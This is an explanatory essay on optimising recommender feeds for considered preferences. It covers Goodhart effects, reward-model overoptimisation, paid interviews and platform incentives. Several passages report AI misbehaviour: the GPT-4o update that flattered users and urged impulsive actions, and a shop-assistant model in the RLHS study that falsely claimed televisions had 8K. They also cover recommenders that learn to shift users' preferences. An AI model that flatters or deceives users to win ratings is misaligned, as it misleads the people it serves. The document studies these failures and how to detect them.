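Unfamiliar situations are hard to recognise, and a rule based on uncertainty would have missed Ruth. She clicked on the lecture, finished it and gave it five stars, so before the first interviews a model would have predicted with high confidence that she'd stand by her rating. The operator should therefore also send a small random share of high-confidence cases to interview, whatever the rule recommends. Even ten such interviews can reveal a serious error. Suppose the model gives viewers like Ruth a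 90% chance of standing by their top marks for sensational lectures, and the true figure is 30%. In ten random interviews with these viewers, about three would stand by their marks. If the model were right, five or fewer would do so only about once in 600 tries, so the operator would know that something was wrong and could use its next interviews to find out what.

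## How optimisation breaks the proxies, and how to notice

Random interviews would expose the model's mistake about viewers like Ruth, but ranking made that mistake more likely to reach her. A ranker puts the highest-scoring videos at the top, and some videos score highly because the model overrates them. A proxy can therefore be accurate about ordinary videos and much less accurate about the few that the app shows. Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps rising while the thing it stands for levels off or falls.

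### Picking the best of 1,000

Suppose the app has 1,000 lectures and picks the one with the highest proxy score. The target is the verdict Ruth would give in an interview. Proxy and target scores are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5, and each is measured in standard deviations from its own average. The highest of 1,000 such proxy scores is about 3.2. A lecture with a proxy score of *z* has an expected target score of *r* × *z*, where *r* is the correlation, so the chosen lecture's expected target score is 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6.

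The app's pick is still better for Ruth than a random lecture, which would score zero on average. But the best lecture in the catalogue would have scored about 3.2 on the target. To explain the gap, we can treat the proxy as the target plus an unrelated error. A correlation of 0.5 means the error has three times the variance of the target, so on average three quarters of the winner's lead on the proxy is error, even though the errors of all 1,000 lectures average out to zero.

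A model fitted to interview verdicts corrects for this. It learns to halve the proxy score, so the operator expects a target score of 1.6, which matches the result. Selecting from more lectures still improves the result. The best of a million would score about 4.9 on the proxy and 2.4 on the target.

### Rare large errors

Now suppose that the proxy is exactly right about 970 of the lectures, but has random errors on the other 30 with a standard deviation ten times the target's. The correlation across the catalogue is still 0.5, so a routine accuracy check wouldn't distinguish this proxy from the last one. But the top-scoring lecture will almost certainly be one of the 30. Its score will be about 20 times the target's standard deviation, nearly all of it error. A straight-line correction fitted to the whole catalogue would predict that the lecture's true value is about 5 standard deviations,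 when on average it is 0.2.

Being less selective helps a great deal here, although it would have hurt before.

| Errors in the proxy | Target value of the top lecture | Target value of a random pick from the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate errors everywhere | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Very large errors in 30 lectures, none in the rest | 0.2 | 1.6 |

In the second case, about 13 of the top 50 lectures are there because of errors, and the other 37 are among the best.

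Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the strength of this effect depends on how common very large errors in the measure are. They find only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed. They also study power-law errors, where huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. In that case, if the quantity the measure stands for has an upper limit, selecting harder on the measure raises that quantity at first but later brings it back down to the average of the unselected items.

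For errors like these, they suggest that an operator shouldn't select a smaller share of items than about:

√(1/*r*² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.99, selection is safe only if it keeps at least the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995, which no survey comes close to, and a feed shows far less than 1% of the catalogue. These figures describe a bad case in which errors follow a power law, and nobody has shown that errors in predicted verdicts do. If the app ranks by a predicted probability, no error can exceed 100 percentage points, which rules out the most extreme cases. The feed could still fill with lectures that have a predicted probability of 95% and a true probability of 30%.

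It also matters whether errors are related to quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which worse items tend to have larger errors, and the highest proxy scores go with the lowest values of the target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) uses a similar idea to explain a puzzle about reward models, which developers train to predict which chatbot answers people prefer and then use to train the chatbot. The reward models it examined made few extreme errors, so optimising them should have been safe if the errors were unrelated to quality. Yet earlier experiments had found that optimising small reward models eventually made answers worse. The paper suggests that people may also dislike the features that earn an answer too high a score. The gold-coin lecture fits this well, because its alarming title attracts clicks, and a speaker who wants to alarm people has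 good reason to leave out his sources.

### How far a given amount of data can go

Those earlier experiments come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which a fixed "gold" model stood in for human judges. The researchers trained smaller proxies on its judgments, then optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the best achievable result depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Let *M* be the number of comparisons used to train it, *p* the share of items that are relevant to a given request, and σ the standard deviation of the items' true value. *K* measures how far the optimised system has moved from the original one. For picking the best of *N* items, the usual formula is *K* = log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so the best of 1,000 corresponds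 to *K* = 5.9. In their model, the average gain in true value can't exceed:

σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*))

Optimising harder raises *K*, but once *K* passes the other term, the data can't support any further gain. The operator should therefore let *K* grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. An operator with 1,000 relevant comparisons would gain little by choosing among a million candidates instead of a few thousand, and risks choosing mostly for the proxy's errors.

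The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. A curve based on the square root of log *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these scores without noise added to the gold model's judgments, and about 95% or 96% with it. On that curve, 500 times as much data raises the highest gold score by only about 40%.

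These results come from chatbot answers, with one AI model standing in for everyone's preferences. A real feed also changes its users and attracts people who want to manipulate it, so the limit for Ruth's app could be lower. The logarithm still gives an operator reason to doubt that a few more surveys of the same kind would fix overoptimisation.

### Pleasing the quick judgment

People like agreement and good news, so a system trained on quick judgments learns to supply both. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honest advice. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

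OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of what went wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not isolate how much the ratings contributed.

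Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over the testers' impressions. In a cascade, this amounts to overruling a few careful judgments because many quick ones disagree.

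Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small language models as shop assistants to reproduce the same problem and test a remedy. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant could see which televisions had it. In the usual training, a larger language model played the customer and judged the assistant straight after the conversation. As training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the actual value of their purchases fell. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K when neither did.

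In the other version, called hindsight simulation, the simulated customer learned what had happened after the purchase (for instance, that the television lacked 8K) before judging the assistant. This works because exaggeration can raise the customer's hopes but can't change the simulated television. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the assistant's sales talk doesn't influence it.

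Two hundred people then shopped with one assistant or the other, rated it, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Value is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable item. Regret is based on whether buyers chose to return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after consequences |
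|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The top row alone would have given an operator no reason to prefer the honest assistant. The other rows show a large difference, and they come from real people, although the training used simulated ones. But it is much harder to simulate what forty minutes of economics will do for Ruth than whether a television has 8K, and her hindsight also has errors. In practice, a video app could collect some ratings after users have seen the facts about a video, and train on those.

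People also have to find out about the consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that could weaken a person's own judgment by distorting their beliefs, replacing their values with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their values. For example, a user might ask whether a partner is manipulative, get a confident yes, and send the break-up message Claude drafted. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, Anthropic found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in only about 1 in 1,300, and lower rates for the other two risks.

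The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, and some of these users wrote that they regretted the messages they had sent. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. Ruth would be in the same position if she bought the gold coins and never learned what they were worth.

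Raters may differ from other users, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so the study can't show that the risky answers caused the higher ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses in training. It predicts which answers people prefer, and had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite bad answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick among them. Optimising harder, by picking from more answers, didn't substantially raise the share of disempowering ones, as optimising for raw ratings might, but it didn't substantially lower it either.

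### Changing the user

A recommender can get more favourable answers by improving the videos or by changing the person who judges them. Suppose six months of alarming videos convince Ruth that universities hide the truth about money. An interviewer then tells her that the gold-coin seller gives no sources, and she says she doesn't mind. Her verdict in the app's favour is honest and considered, but the app helped to produce it. The cascade's ordinary corrections would not detect this, because they all use the interview as the standard.

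El-Mhamdi and Hoang show in a toy simulation how badly optimising a proxy can go. The simulated user's tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the measure used to choose a recommender underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate recommenders, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The best candidate scored 56,539 on real satisfaction, but the one that did best on the measure scored only 986. They add that tests on a fixed set of past data can't reveal this kind of failure, because the data doesn't change in response to the recommender.

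Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to look for such changes before launch:

1. Take records of what past recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's preferences at each moment, by requiring that those preferences explain the next choice.
3. Simulate a new recommender. The model predicts the user's preferences, the recommender offers some items, the simulated user picks one, and that choice goes into the history for the next round.
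4. Compare the resulting preferences with ones that seem safe.

The researchers use two safe comparisons: the preferences people started with, and those they would have developed if the recommender had shown them random items. They then train the new recommender to maximise:

value by current preferences + *a* × value by starting preferences + *b* × value by preferences after a random feed

The weights *a* and *b* set how strongly to penalise a shift. If a recommender turns cookery fans into gold enthusiasts and then shows them gold videos, it does well on the current-preferences term and badly on the other two.

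The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. One recommender optimised only for the next choice. The others planned ahead, with or without the penalty.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences after a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
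| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The unpenalised planner scored best when judged by the preferences users ended up with, which are the only ones an ordinary survey would measure, and worst when judged by the preferences they had before. The penalty removed most of the preference shift but moderately reduced current value.

For those results, the researchers trained and scored the recommenders with the users' true preferences, which no operator has. When they used the preferences inferred by their model instead, the penalised planner still ranked far above the unpenalised one. But the model estimated the unpenalised planner's total at 7.2, when the true total was 3.4. The estimate was least reliable for this planner, the one that most needed checking. This is the selection problem again, because the planner had been trained against the same model that scored it.

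Carroll and colleagues built their simulation so that a recommender that planned ahead would gain by changing people's preferences. The simulation shows that their method can detect and reduce manipulation, but not how much manipulation happens on real platforms. The method also needs a model of how preferences turn into choices. It tolerated some error in that model in the simulation, but the model is hard to specify for real users.

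A more basic objection is that some changes are welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that the random feed is a poor standard for natural change, and that an operator has to find out what people want their preferences to become. One of the two, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. If Ruth comes to love long economics lectures, as she hoped to, a penalty on change would count this against the app. They suggest asking people what they want their preferences to become before a recommendation changes those preferences, but admit that a recommender might then try to change the answer.

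That makes the penalty more useful for flagging shifts to investigate than for judging whether they're bad. If the simulation predicts a large shift, the operator can interview some users before launch and ask whether they'd welcome it. The timing matters because nearly everyone may approve of the shift once it has happened.

### Attacks from outside

Outsiders can also optimise against the proxy. For example, fake accounts could attack Christiano's virtual moderation by teaching the model that a certain pattern of votes means "hide". An attacker might use the pattern on 200 junk comments, then on five good comments by a rival, which the model would then hide.

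Christiano replied with a guarantee from learning theory, but it covers only the total number of mistakes. The pattern helps the model hide 200 junk comments, some of which it would otherwise have missed, so the total may fall even though the model also hides five good comments.

The attacker can also generate so much junk that ordinary readers get tired of voting on it. The model then has little but fake votes to learn from. Christiano replied that no forum can survive an attacker with unlimited convincing accounts, so a forum has to limit how many an attacker can get. It could admit people through existing friendships, charge newcomers a small fee, or check their identity. If fake accounts stay a small minority, each honest member only has to deal with a little junk. He also thought a forum could reasonably try the system, because the stakes were low and existing voting systems were already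 insecure.

The stakes are higher for a large video app, where a good position in the feed is worth money. Sending surveys to randomly chosen users helps less than it seems to, because fake accounts can respond at a much higher rate than real users. Suppose 1% of accounts are fake and answer every survey, while 2% of real users answer. Out of 100,000 surveys, the app gets 1,000 fake answers and 1,980 real ones, so a third of the answers are fake. Weighting by response rate would fix this only if the operator could tell which accounts were fake.

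Interviews are much harder to fake, at least if the operator checks who is taking part, so the operator can compare survey answers with interview verdicts separately for new accounts, accounts that answer unusually often, and groups of accounts that behave alike. If a group's ratings help predict the verdicts of people outside it, the model can use them. Otherwise it should give them little weight, whether the accounts are fake or just careless.

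### Checks to run, in order

The operator can start by interviewing users about what the system now selects. Interviews from before the launch covered videos chosen by an older ranking, so they can't show which prediction errors the new one exploits. Suppose the model predicts that users would stand by 80% of the videos at the top of their feeds. The operator interviews 100 users, each about one such video picked at random, and 62 stand by theirs. The gap is 18 points, with a margin of error of about 10.

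The operator should also interview 100 users about videos that the app put into feeds at random. If the model's predictions are only 2 points too high for those, they are fine for ordinary videos and selection is causing the larger error. If they are 18 points too high for both the random and the selected videos, the cause is something else, such as a change in who answers surveys. At $50 an interview, the two samples cost $10,000 in total.

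These interviews can't detect a change in the users themselves, so the operator also needs to keep a random 1% or 2% of users on the old ranking for a year or more, as a held-out group. It then asks people from both groups to judge the same videos, given the same facts. Suppose 75% of users with the new ranking stand by a set of sensational lectures, compared with 60% in the held-out group. Since both groups judged the same lectures, the new ranking has probably changed what people think of them. With 400 interviews in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points. The interviewer can then describe the change to people in the held-out group and ask whether they would want it.

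The comparison should include people who have left the app, since one ranking may drive away more of its critics than the other. It should also run for more than a month, because Facebook's test of removing quality measures would have given the wrong answer if it had stopped then. An old ranking isn't a neutral standard, so it would be useful to add a small group with partly random feeds, if those users agree to put up with them. That would be closer to Carroll and colleagues' comparison.

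Next, the operator should keep one stage out of training. For Ruth's app, this could be a yearly conversation with a few hundred users, run by people who don't work on the ranking. OpenAI's expert testers played a similar role, and their doubts were informative because nobody had trained the model to satisfy them. OpenAI has since committed to letting such judgments block a launch, even if A/B tests look good.

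A stage kept out of training can still give inflated results if the operator uses it to choose between versions. Suppose the operator tries 20 equally good rankings, holds 100 of these conversations about each, and launches the one with the best result. Each result has a standard error of about 5 points, and the highest of 20 will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, so the winner will seem about 9 points better than it is. It is safer to use this stage rarely, and only to veto a launch.

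Finally, the operator needs to write down a threshold for stopping and retraining before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a team that has spent months on a new ranking will find reasons to doubt the interviews. Suppose the operator gradually raises the weight of the predicted verdict in the ranking formula and conducts 400 new interviews at each step.

| Weight of predicted verdict | Users the model expects to stand by top videos | Users who do in fresh interviews |
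|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 57% |
| 2 | 68% | 62% |
| 4 | 76% | 63% |
| 8 | 84% | 55% |

A reasonable rule is to stop once the gap reaches 10 points, or once the prediction rises without a clear rise in the verdicts. Either condition stops the operator at a weight of 4, before users get the feed in the last row. The operator should then go back to a weight of 2 and retrain. For routine checks with only 100 interviews and a predicted 80%, the 10-point threshold would give a false alarm about once in 100 checks and would catch a true gap of 15 points nearly nine times in ten.

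Retraining should use the interviews that revealed the gap, because they cover the videos the model overrates. But those interviews can't test the model once it has been trained on them, and the new ranking will favour any videos the model still overrates. The operator therefore needs new interviews after every retraining. In the meantime, the operator can make the ranking less selective, for instance by showing a random video from the top 50 instead of always showing the top one.

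## Why users would deliberate and platforms would pay for it

A cascade will last only if users and the operator both gain enough from it. Each new interview takes half an hour that a user like Ruth could spend watching a cookery programme, and money that the operator could spend on marketing. Some interviews will only show that the latest ranking made things worse.

### When answering pays off for the user

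A careful answer costs Ruth time now and may improve many later evenings. She comes out ahead if:

*k* × *t* < *p* × *g* × *H*

Here *t* is the time it takes her to answer, and *k* is how much she dislikes spending it that way. If *k* is 2, a minute of questions is as bad for her as losing two minutes of free time. *H* is the time she will spend on the app while the answer is still useful, *p* is the chance that the app acts on the answer, and *g* is the resulting improvement. If *g* is 1%, the improvement to each hour on the app is worth 36 seconds of free time to her.

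Suppose Ruth uses the app for 40 minutes a day and her answers stay useful for six months, which makes *H* about 120 hours. If *k* is 2 and *p* is 50%, a half-hour interview is equivalent to losing an hour of free time, and it is worthwhile for her if the improvement is more than 1.7%, or one minute in every hour. Under the same assumptions, a neighbour who uses the app for ten minutes a week would need an improvement of about 46%.

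| What the app asks for | Time | Break-even improvement for Ruth | For her neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One follow-up question | 4 seconds | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| A short questionnaire | 38 seconds | 0.04% | 1% |
| An interview | 30 minutes | 1.7% | 46% |

Ruth should answer almost any short question that might improve her feed. The interview could well be worth her time too, but her neighbour should turn it down. An operator who relies on users' self-interest will therefore hear mostly from heavy users, which is another source of response bias.

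The 38 seconds come from an experiment that Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi report in *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?* (2020). They gave about 500 people one of four questionnaires each, then had everyone bookmark articles and images they might want to return to. They used a model to predict the bookmarks from the questionnaire answers. The model's score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of bookmarks it predicted.

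| Questionnaire | Median time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite categories | 16 seconds | 0.30 |
| Personality test | 29 seconds | 0.26 |
| Qualities, activities, inspirations and goals | 38 seconds | 0.34 |
| Ratings of twelve items | 55 seconds | 0.30 |

The longest questionnaire did no better than the shortest, so asking more questions can waste users' time. The best questionnaire took 22 seconds longer than picking categories, and Ruth would recover that time if it improved her feed by 0.02%. But each test covered only about 24 people, and the model was predicting quick bookmarks rather than considered preferences.

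Few users will do this sum, and they couldn't do it accurately anyway. Ruth can see how long a question takes, but not whether the app will use her answer. Harper, Li and colleagues (2005), in *An Economic Model of User Rating in an Online Recommender System*, studied what people actually respond to. In their model, a MovieLens user rates films to get better recommendations and because rating is fun, and stops when the next rating isn't worth the time. The best number of ratings is:

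*x* = [*βγ*/(*c* − *f*)]^(1/(1 − *β*))

Here *γ* is how much the user values better recommendations, *c* is the time each rating takes, and *f* is the fun of giving it. *β* measures how unusual the user's taste is, which matters because other people's ratings are less help to someone with rare tastes. If *β* is 0.5, halving *c* − *f* makes the user rate four times as many films.

They fitted a version of the model to survey answers and records from about 350 users, and it explained 34% of the variation in how much people rated. Users who found rating fun and those with unusual tastes rated more. How much people valued better recommendations had no clear effect, but the researchers measured this badly because many users refused to put a price on a free website, so the value had to be estimated from other data. The users were also enthusiasts who had rated 694 films on average. The researchers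 had expected to get more ratings by building features that showed people how much their ratings helped others. Despite these limits, they now thought it might work better to make rating more enjoyable.

### One person's answers help everyone

Ruth's answers also improve other people's feeds, which the break-even sum leaves out. *The Market for Evaluations* (Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 1999) treats opinions about products as public goods, which people undersupply because most of the benefit goes to others. People also have a reason to wait, since they can learn from those who try a product first.

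Suppose ten people with the same tastes are considering a new forty-minute lecture. It has a 30% chance of being good. A good lecture is worth 10 units to each viewer, and a bad one wastes time worth 6 units. The expected value of watching is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.2, so nobody watches. But if one person watches and tells the rest, the other nine can watch only if it is good. Each of them then expects to gain 3 units, or 27 in total, while the first viewer expects to lose 1.2. If each of the nine paid her 0.2, she would expect to gain too.

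Avery and his co-authors propose that a computerised broker work out who should go first and set the payments. The first viewer gets the same amount whether she liked the lecture or not, so she has no reason to lie. They prove that such a scheme can produce the best number of evaluations in the best order. It can also have any two of three other properties, but can't guarantee all three: the payments balance, everyone who does the same thing faces the same price, and everybody joins voluntarily. An app can give up balanced payments by putting in its own money.

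Interviews benefit users as a whole much more than the person interviewed. If an interview would improve Ruth's feed by 0.5%, it is worth 18 minutes of free time to her but takes 60, so she should refuse. But if it is also worth one second to each of 10,000 other viewers, that adds 167 minutes. The better a cascade works, the more tempting free riding becomes, because a model that learns well from other people's interviews will improve Ruth's feed even if she doesn't give one.

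The operator only has to pay a small random sample of users well enough that most of them agree to deliberate. At $50 each, 400 interviews cost $20,000, which is two cents per user for an app with a million users.

### Ways to reward careful answers

The easiest reward is a visible change to the user's own feed. After the interview, the app could show Ruth which videos it has moved up or down because of what she said, and let her undo any change. If this convinces her that the app will certainly act on her answers, her break-even improvement falls from 1.7% to 0.8%. But it rewards her only for the benefit to herself, and it encourages her to answer strategically, just as people already behave strategically by skipping songs they like.

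Telling people how they compare with others can also get more answers, but it can lead those who already answer a lot to answer less. *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities* (Chen, Harper and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment that showed MovieLens users how many films the median user had rated. Users below the median then rated 530% more films a month, while those above it rated 62% fewer. If one person goes from 1 rating a month to 6.3 and another from 20 to 7.6, the site gets fewer ratings overall, though they are spread more evenly between the two. The comparison also rewards users for rating more films, not for thinking carefully about their ratings.

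Cash is more reliable. Schnabel and colleagues paid $2 for a session that took 5.5 minutes on average, or about $22 an hour. At that rate, Ruth's half hour would account for $11 of a $50 interview. People earn a flat fee even if they answer carelessly, so the interviewer should repeat a question or two in different words to catch those who aren't paying attention.

With a paid panel, like the one Facebook ran, the operator can train people to judge many videos and follow their verdicts over time. But after a hundred videos, panel members will look up the speaker out of habit, which Ruth never does. Their clicks will no longer resemble those of ordinary users, so they can't show how ordinary users' clicks relate to their verdicts. To learn that, the operator can interview randomly chosen users once each. A panel is better suited to checking facts about videos.

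The operator could also pay for accuracy with a *scoring rule*, a formula that pays people according to how their forecasts turn out. Suppose Ruth forecasts the chance that another viewer will stand by a lecture after an interview, and the app pays her, in dollars:

1 − (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the viewer stands by it and 0 otherwise. If Ruth believes the chance is 60%, a forecast of 60% earns her 76 cents on average, while a forecast of 100% earns her only 60 cents. She earns the most on average by forecasting what she really believes.

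This works only if somebody can observe the outcome later, and nobody can check Ruth's preference that way. Paying her to match other people's answers is a poor substitute. If 80% of viewers prefer the university lecture, someone who prefers the cookery programme would match a random viewer at most 20% of the time by telling the truth and 80% of the time by lying. Avery and colleagues warn that such payments produce "Yes Men" and encourage people to collude. One remedy they suggest is to punish everyone if agreement is far higher than normal, but that would catch only collusion. A flat fee is safer for questions of taste.

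### Whether people use controls, and whether controls work

Controls such as "Not interested" are the most common way for users to shape a feed deliberately. The 23 people in an earlier part of Schnabel and colleagues' work gave a barely enthusiastic average of 3.3 out of 5 when asked whether they would put in effort to help a website learn their preferences faster. The paper also says that users are willing to give feedback when it gives them a sense of control. Its source for this, *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues, 2018), found that people were more satisfied with a feed that had a control, whether or not the control worked.

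Even that effect may be small. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed. Some had a slider that adjusted how popular the tweets were, some had one that secretly shuffled them, and some had no slider. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 1 point in the 2018 study. Only 30% of people with a slider used it. Those who did felt slightly more in control, even when the slider was fake. An operator can't expect users to be much more satisfied just because a control exists, and users' feeling of control isn't evidence that it works.

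Two tests of YouTube's real controls reached very different results. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, gave volunteers a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button. In Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, nothing. The researchers counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. According to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these recommendations, removing the video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

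*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) found that "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of unwanted recommendations from the homepage. But its users were computer programs that each watched many videos on a single topic and then pressed the same button repeatedly. Mozilla's volunteers were people with mixed habits, and some probably kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected. The button can apparently work when someone uses it persistently and does nothing to contradict it, but Ruth's clicks may easily outweigh one tap.

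Liu and colleagues also found that 44% of the people they surveyed didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. Mozilla found that people gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos with its one-click button and 37 without it, though the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers left out the people who gave the most feedback. They found no sign that the button made anyone watch less.

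Defaults matter even more. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* cites an internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn the setting on, 0.72% did, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. About a third of users apparently keep whichever setting they are given, so neither figure is a good estimate of how many would, on reflection, want likes hidden.

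Even rare feedback can improve the ranking for everyone. Facebook users pressed negative buttons only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes and used its predictions in the ranking, survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. Most of those who benefited had probably never pressed a negative button, and so were free riding on the few who had.

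### What ranking by engagement earns

Platforms rank by predicted clicks and likes because people then come back more often. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that in experiments such feeds typically have 1% to 9% more daily users in the long run than chronological ones, and people spend 10% to 99% more time on them. The published results fit the range for time spent. When researchers gave some users chronological feeds for three months in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

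These effects are large, and an operator who stopped predicting engagement would probably lose users. But a chronological feed is ordered with almost no regard to what people want, so beating it doesn't show that engagement is the best thing to predict. The ranked feeds in these experiments also used measures of quality, which may explain some of the difference. None of the experiments compared ranking by predicted engagement with ranking by considered preferences.

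Cunningham says that executives care more about retention than engagement, and would give up a good deal of engagement for it. Individual teams still get targets for engagement because it is easier to measure. The tests that decide whether to launch a change usually last only a week or two, so a team can drop a change that would have helped in the long run. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.

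### When considered preferences and revenue agree

Retention and considered preferences tend to agree when people find out that something was disappointing and have somewhere else to go. Cunningham writes that if shops sold apples only by their looks, we would get beautiful apples with no taste. But customers who bite into a bland apple can go to another shop. Ruth, however, may never find out about the gold coins. Cunningham reports that people often rate misinformation as informative and worth their time, and that showing less abuse, nudity and partisan politics often lowers retention.

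They can also conflict when people would rather spend less time on the app. Advertising revenue depends on the number of users, the time each one spends and the revenue per minute, while subscription revenue depends on the number of subscribers and the price. If revenue per minute and the price stay the same, some possible results of a new ranking are:

| Effect of the new ranking | Advertising revenue | Subscription revenue |
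|---|---|---|
| 9% more users, each spending 30% less time | −24% | +9% |
| 6% more users, each spending 5% less time | +1% | +6% |
| 2% more users, each spending 5% less time | −3% | +2% |
| 20% fewer users, because they found what they needed and left | −20% | −20% |

An advertising-funded app might lose no money by replacing Ruth's sensational lectures with good ones of the same length, but it would lose money by helping her get to bed earlier, unless she stayed a user for longer. A subscription removes the conflict over her bedtime but not the one in the last row of the table.

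Interviews may also have a benefit that isn't counted in these figures. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) point out in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that a recommender depends on what creators decide to make, and that it has far more information than any creator about what users want. Ruth's interviewer learned that she skipped the university lecture but would have watched fifteen minutes of it. No ranking could have offered her a shorter version, because none existed. But if two hundred interviewees say the same, the platform can tell the university, which may then make one.

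### Two views of the incentives

Forethought accepts that advertising-funded platforms aren't aligned with users' interests, but doesn't think this rules out better feeds. On reflection, users should prefer a feed they endorse, which gives anyone who builds one a lasting advantage. A new company could build its own platform or an add-on that filters an existing one. AI makes custom software cheaper to build, and it may help creators make things that are both gripping and worthwhile, in which case a better feed need not be duller. If large platforms began losing users to healthier feeds, their incentives would change.

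Griffith, in *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, replies that the main problem is economic and that better technology won't solve it. About twelve years earlier, he had built the recommendation page for a job site. It simply showed people the jobs that others with similar viewing histories had looked at. He thinks it worked because employers paid for the site and, like job seekers, wanted good matches.

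Dating apps also succeed when the user leaves for good, but their users pay them directly. At $20 a month, an app that finds someone a partner in three weeks earns $20, while one that keeps them hopeful for two years earns $480. Griffith expects the same financial pressure to defeat a feed that people endorse, even if long studies show that it makes them happier. If users spend 30% less time on the feed and see 30% fewer adverts, a manager will be told to "balance" it with engagement until little of the improvement is left.

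His argument explains why a better prediction of Ruth's verdict might never reach her feed. But his own case shows that it matters which page brings in the money as well as who pays. The recommendation page earned nothing directly, and for a while it drew so many people away from the search page, which did earn money, that it cost his employer thousands of dollars a day. He reports traffic rather than how many people got jobs they were glad of, so the case is weak evidence that the recommendations were good.

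Relying on advertising doesn't rule out every improvement either. When YouTube changed how it handled tabloid-style videos, watch time fell at first, but YouTube kept the change long enough to see a later gain. Griffith's argument is strongest when users would want to use the app less, because then there may be no later gain to wait for.

The weak point in Forethought's case is the phrase "on reflection", because people choose apps much as they choose videos, quickly and out of habit. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people felt better off with recommendations based on their ideals but were only slightly more willing to use the service again. A better feed may therefore attract few people who aren't already unhappy with their current one. Forethought and Griffith agree on much of the remedy, since both think it could work if users paid directly, but they disagree about how many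 people would pay.

### Advertising, subscriptions, add-ons and regulation

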